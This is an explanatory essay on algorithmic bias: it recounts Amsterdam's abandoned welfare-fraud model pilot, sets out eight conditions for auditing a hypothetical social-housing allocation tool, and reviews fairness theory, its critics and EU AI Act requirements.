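The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's personal data this way.

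The training data were a weak point. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from caseworkers' earlier suspicions. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

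### The city's definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

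The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth is worse for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the second, the *false positive share*, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

A model can satisfy the city's definition and still flag people who don't need investigating more often in one group than in the other. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data needed investigating, compared with 60% of the non-Dutch. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would satisfy the definition, but it would flag 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

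### A correction that worked until the pilot

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reinvestigated the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

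Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers. They showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more, and did the reverse for the other cases. On the same test applications, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to the Algorithm Register entry for residents, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

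Other gaps remained or grew. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong had widened. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, which the city had not tested for, and this gap grew too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for migrants in general might still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

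In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 new applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking cases that needed investigating.

openresearch.amsterdam, which describes the project from the city's side, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' claim that investigations increased is better supported than the site's brief summary, because the city ran Lighthouse's tests on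 the real data and returned the totals.

On bias, "inconclusive" may be fair, because a percentage difference without the underlying counts isn't enough to tell whether the gap is due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, which gives *z* = 1.4 and could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same percentage difference would give *z* = 2.5, which chance would rarely produce.

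Nobody has established why the results changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, probably because the training data contained so many cases that merited investigation. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why the bias reversed. The developers may have overcorrected when they reweighted the data, as other developers may have done with language models that came to favour Black names. The new applicants may also have differed from the old ones, which would matter because reweighting removes the link between group and label only in the data that developers reweight.

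### The decision to stop

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

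The city then went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that this decision also had biased results. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center.

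Chen's question is a good one, but the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model to the caseworkers. The model flagged more people, found errors at about the same rate and may have been biased in a new direction. Stopping the pilot was therefore reasonable, although it left the caseworkers' bias uncorrected.

De Zwart went further and doubted that the city should be predicting misconduct among welfare applicants at all. He asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model could also be biased, overlooking eligible people more often in some groups than in others. But a false positive would lead to an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

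## What a bias-free design would have to specify and show

No test could have made Amsterdam certain that its welfare model would not discriminate, because "free of bias" is too broad a claim to check. A designer can make a narrower, checkable claim, such as "Last year the system passed over urgent cases in these groups at rates within five percentage points of each other, and it did better than the staff it replaced." To make such a claim, a designer has to meet eight conditions.

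A hypothetical city has 1,000 social flats to let this year and 5,000 eligible applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A home is urgently needed by 750 households in group A and 1,250 in group B. The city wants software that scores each household's need and ranks the applicants.

### 1. The kind of bias and the groups

A score can be right on average and still perpetuate past discrimination, so the city has to say what it means by "bias". Here, a system is unbiased if households with equally urgent needs have the same chance of a home, whatever their ethnicity, sex, disability or class.

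The design also has to name the groups in advance, because every imperfect score fails for some group. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, two disability categories and three classes make 60 combinations, with an average of 83 applicants in each. If the city tested all 60 at the usual 5% level, about three would appear to be treated unfairly by chance alone. To show that it has met this condition, the city would publish a dated list of groups and combinations, with reasons, before anyone sees results.

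### 2. A target that measures what the city wants

A better target than past lettings is whether a household would become homeless within a year if it got no flat. Past lettings would be convenient to use, but they record what caseworkers decided. The city might measure homelessness with shelter records, but these miss people who sleep on a relative's sofa. If people in one group do this more often, the records will understate that group's risk.

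To show that the score measures need, the city could send trained assessors to visit a random sample of applicants without seeing their scores, then compare the assessors' judgements with the scores in each group. Sellers of hiring software rarely offer anything similar. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) writes that they advertise that their products pass bias audits but, as far as he knows, have never allowed independent audits of whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that made this mistake equally often for every group could still pass a bias audit.

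### 3. A fairness criterion, and someone with the authority to choose it

In many systems the relative cost of the two kinds of error determines the threshold. Here the number of flats determines it, and each flat that goes to a household that could have waited leaves an urgent one without. The city still has to choose between rules. Even if the tool identified urgent cases perfectly, these two would give different results:

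| Rule | Flats for group A | Flats for group B | Urgent cases housed, A | Urgent cases housed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of urgent cases | 375 | 625 | 50% | 50% |
| Same share of all applicants | 500 | 500 | 67% | 40% |

The second rule achieves demographic parity by passing over more of the urgent cases in group B. Since the flats are meant for people in need, the city might choose the first rule and allow a gap of up to five points.

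The city can use a formula from Smola and Smola to check whether its demands are compatible. For a yes-or-no decision, the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in error rates must be at least the gap in base rates multiplied by the tool's usefulness. Usefulness here is the share of urgent cases the tool selects minus the share of other cases it selects. Under the first rule, this minimum is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0) = 10 points, which equals the gap between selecting 15% of group A and 25% of group B. If councillors insisted that neither gap exceed three points, the tool's usefulness could be at most 0.06/0.2 = 0.3.

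Programmers have no authority to make this choice for the public, but they often end up making it. Narayanan describes how the algorithms that allocate donated organs came to put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, ahead of other values without much public debate. He also cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract and only discover them by comparing actual policies. The council should therefore see several rules, with figures showing whom each would house, and vote on them in public, with the minutes as evidence of its choice.

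Surveys can help designers weigh the harms of different errors. Narayanan cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given length of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. A city could similarly ask how much longer people would wait for a flat to avoid a month in a shelter.

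### 4. Data on groups, including class

The city can leave ethnicity out of the score, but it can't test for a gap between ethnic groups without recording ethnicity. Few organisations record class, so auditors often use the poverty of an applicant's neighbourhood instead.

A poor proxy for class hides part of the gap. Suppose the tool passes over 60% of urgent working-class households and 50% of other urgent households, and the two groups are the same size. If an auditor infers class from neighbourhood and is right 75% of the time, the measured rates will be 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 57.5% for households labelled working-class and 52.5% for the rest. The measured gap is five points, so a tool with a true gap of ten would just meet the city's limit. The city should ask applicants directly, for example about their parents' occupations, store the answers separately from the scoring data and report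 how many people declined to answer.

### 5. Tests of each kind of decision

A family can't move into a one-bedroom flat, so the city has to test family homes separately. Pooling all the lettings could hide a gap, as it did for pymetrics' hiring software.

Each result also needs a margin of error. Suppose the tool passes over 200 of 400 urgent families in group A (50%) and 56 of 100 in group B (56%). The standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.56 × 0.44/100) = 5.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 points in group B's favour to 17 points against it. The gap isn't statistically significant, but its true size could be more than three times the city's limit.

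Even if the measured gap were zero, the city would need about 770 urgent cases from each group to rule out a gap of more than five points. Group A has only 750 a year across all types of home. The city would have to combine several years of data, accept a wider margin or admit that it can't yet support its claim.

### 6. Tests of the whole process, including people

The tool makes only one of the decisions that determine who gets a home. Suppose it treats urgent cases in both groups identically, but households drop out before and after it scores them:

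| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Households in urgent need | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Applied | 750 (75%) | 1,250 (50%) |
| Selected by the tool | 375 (50%) | 625 (50%) |
| Moved in after staff checked their documents | 360 (96%) | 500 (80%) |
| Share of all urgent households housed | 36% | 20% |

An audit of the tool would find no gap. Helping people in group B to apply and find their documents would do more for them than adjusting the model.

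Staff can also respond differently to the same scores. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to research that Narayanan quotes. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, not because the scores were more biased than judges had been. The city therefore needs to track households from their first enquiry until they move in, and record each time staff overrule the tool and why.

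### 7. A comparison with the practice it replaces

To show that the tool is an improvement, the city has to judge caseworkers by the same tests, on the same applications. It should also consider other uses of the money. Suppose caseworkers now let 60% of the flats to urgent cases, and a realistic tool would raise this to 65%. With 1,000 flats, the city would house 650 urgent households instead of 600. If the tool's annual cost could pay for 100 more flats, and caseworkers let 60% of those to urgent cases too, the city would house 660 without the tool. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access can do more good than improving predictions.

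### 8. Appeals, monitoring and a rule for withdrawal

No list of inputs covers every circumstance. An applicant's violent former partner may have just found her address, and the form may have no box for that. She needs to be able to appeal to someone who can change her place in the queue. Narayanan observes that organisations resist such protections because staffing them reduces the savings from automation. Vendors often promise full automation and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision. The city should publish how many appeals succeed in each group, since people used to dealing with officials may appeal more often.

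Applicants change, so the city has to repeat its tests. It could also allocate a few flats by lottery among households with nearly equal scores and follow up on those that miss out, because otherwise it learns little about people near the cut-off.

The city should decide before launch what would make it stop using the tool. For example, it could suspend the tool if the whole 95% interval for any listed gap lies above five points, or if after two years it still can't rule out a gap of ten points. With a rule like this, Amsterdam would have decided in advance which results should end its pilot. The city should also decide in advance what would replace the tool, because returning to unexamined human decisions may bring back another bias.

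### What the Pokémon theorem rules out

A tool that met all eight conditions could still treat the groups differently in some way that nobody tested. Smola and Smola's Pokémon theorem shows that this is true of any finite list of criteria if the groups' data differ at all.

A small example shows why. Suppose the housing tool gives only four scores, and an auditor checks that the groups have the same average score and the same share above 0.5:

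| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.8 | 25% | 35% |

Both groups average 0.5, and half of each scores above 0.5. But if the city selects everyone above 0.7, it selects 25% of group A and 35% of group B.

To construct group B, we change group A's four shares. The changes must add up to zero and leave both of the auditor's measures the same. That gives three equations with four unknowns, so there is always a nonzero solution. If the auditor also checks the share above 0.7, there are four equations and the only solution is no change, so three checks are enough for this tool's scores.

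An applicant's full data can take infinitely many values, so any finite list of checks leaves more unknowns than equations. Smola and Smola prove the general result with geometry. They represent the difference between the groups as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, chosen so that the arrow has zero length only if the groups' data are identical. Each criterion is a direction in this space, and the groups satisfy it when the arrow is at right angles to that direction. An arrow can be at right angles to every direction on a finite list and still have some length, in which case a comparison along the arrow itself reveals the difference.

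The theorem counts any difference in the data as a violation. If group B had more large households, the groups would violate some criterion, though this needn't be unfair to anyone. Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the decision. So the theorem rules out certifying fairness only if fairness requires two groups to be alike in every respect. It also covers only comparisons between groups, not whether similar individuals are treated similarly or what caused a difference.

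An audit can still show that a particular gap is smaller than a stated margin. If a tool puts people in ten bands, comparing the share of each group that falls in each of nine bands shows whether the groups' scores have the same distribution. Well-chosen checks also limit how large the remaining difference can be. On the COMPAS data, the difference left after the two best checks was too small to measure. But a mathematical procedure chose those two because they captured the most variation in the data, and they aren't familiar measures such as error rates. An auditor still has to ask which differences would harm applicants and test for those.

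### Whether meeting the conditions is enough

Defenders of automation can say that this list sets a higher standard than anyone applies to caseworkers. In his essay for ITIF, Moschella argues that software doesn't have to be unbiased, only less biased than the alternative. He also argues that software is easier to correct than experts, who trust their own experience too much, resist admitting mistakes and avoid criticising colleagues.

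The evidence partly supports him. Changing the target of the health program that had used cost to represent illness reduced one measured bias by 84%, but Amsterdam's correction failed in its pilot. Narayanan, a critic, grants that bias is easier to measure in one central system than in many scattered human decisions. He gives several examples of organisations that acted on such findings, including a British police force that changed its risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods.

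His main objection is that equal treatment doesn't make a decision just. He asks us to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be using it to detain people for crimes they hadn't committed, which arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. A defendant can make that complaint without comparing himself with anyone else. Similarly, a family that the city turns down without an explanation is wronged even if the city treats every group this way.

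Narayanan also describes a harm to lower-income people that an audit of a single tool can't detect. Employers use automated interviews and games mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Most of the people who have to take these assessments are therefore applying for low-paid work, even if each tool treats all its applicants alike.

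Green (2022) objects in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that fairness criteria cover only the moment of decision. A college that judges every applicant by the same grades treats them equally when it decides, but it passes on the effects of unequal schooling. Green would reduce both the inequalities before the decision and the harm to people who do badly in it. For housing, the city could help tenants with rent so that fewer become desperate, and offer decent temporary homes so that being passed over does less damage. This would also weaken the conflict between fairness criteria, because groups would have more similar base rates and each score would matter less.

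A defender's best reply is that the city has 1,000 flats to let this year and can't end the housing shortage first. If it rejects the tool, caseworkers will ration the same flats, perhaps with biases that are harder to see. They may give no explanation and have no evidence that their judgements are valid. Good records might help Green's cause, since the table of households that dropped out shows where the city needs to act.

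Green answers that the choice between a "fair" algorithm and the existing system looks unavoidable only to someone who considers the decision in isolation. Narayanan adds that companies have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding questions about whether their products work. He admits it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

How much these objections count against a tool depends on whether the decision has to be made at all. When flats are scarce, somebody has to rank the applicants, so evidence that software does it with less bias is a strong reason to use it. A court doesn't have to detain people for what they might do, so evidence that software selects them more evenly is not a reason to begin detaining them.

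### What EU law requires

The housing tool would be "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives almost the same example, a system that ranks applicants for social housing by income, household size, age, employment status and location. Such a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. Software that uses anonymised data to suggest public services and fill in applications is not high-risk in this category, because it doesn't judge who is eligible.

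The legal text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page resembles several of the conditions above. Developers must:

- state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors
- take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system
- look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where the system's outputs affect its future inputs
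- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases

Article 10 doesn't set a maximum gap or choose between calibration and equal error rates, so the city would still have to decide both.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes testing easier. Organisations that develop or use AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Organisations that only use a system may process the data in this way but don't have to.

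The duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The city would have until August 2030 if it launched its tool in November 2027 and didn't significantly change the design, but would have to comply from the start if it launched in January 2028.
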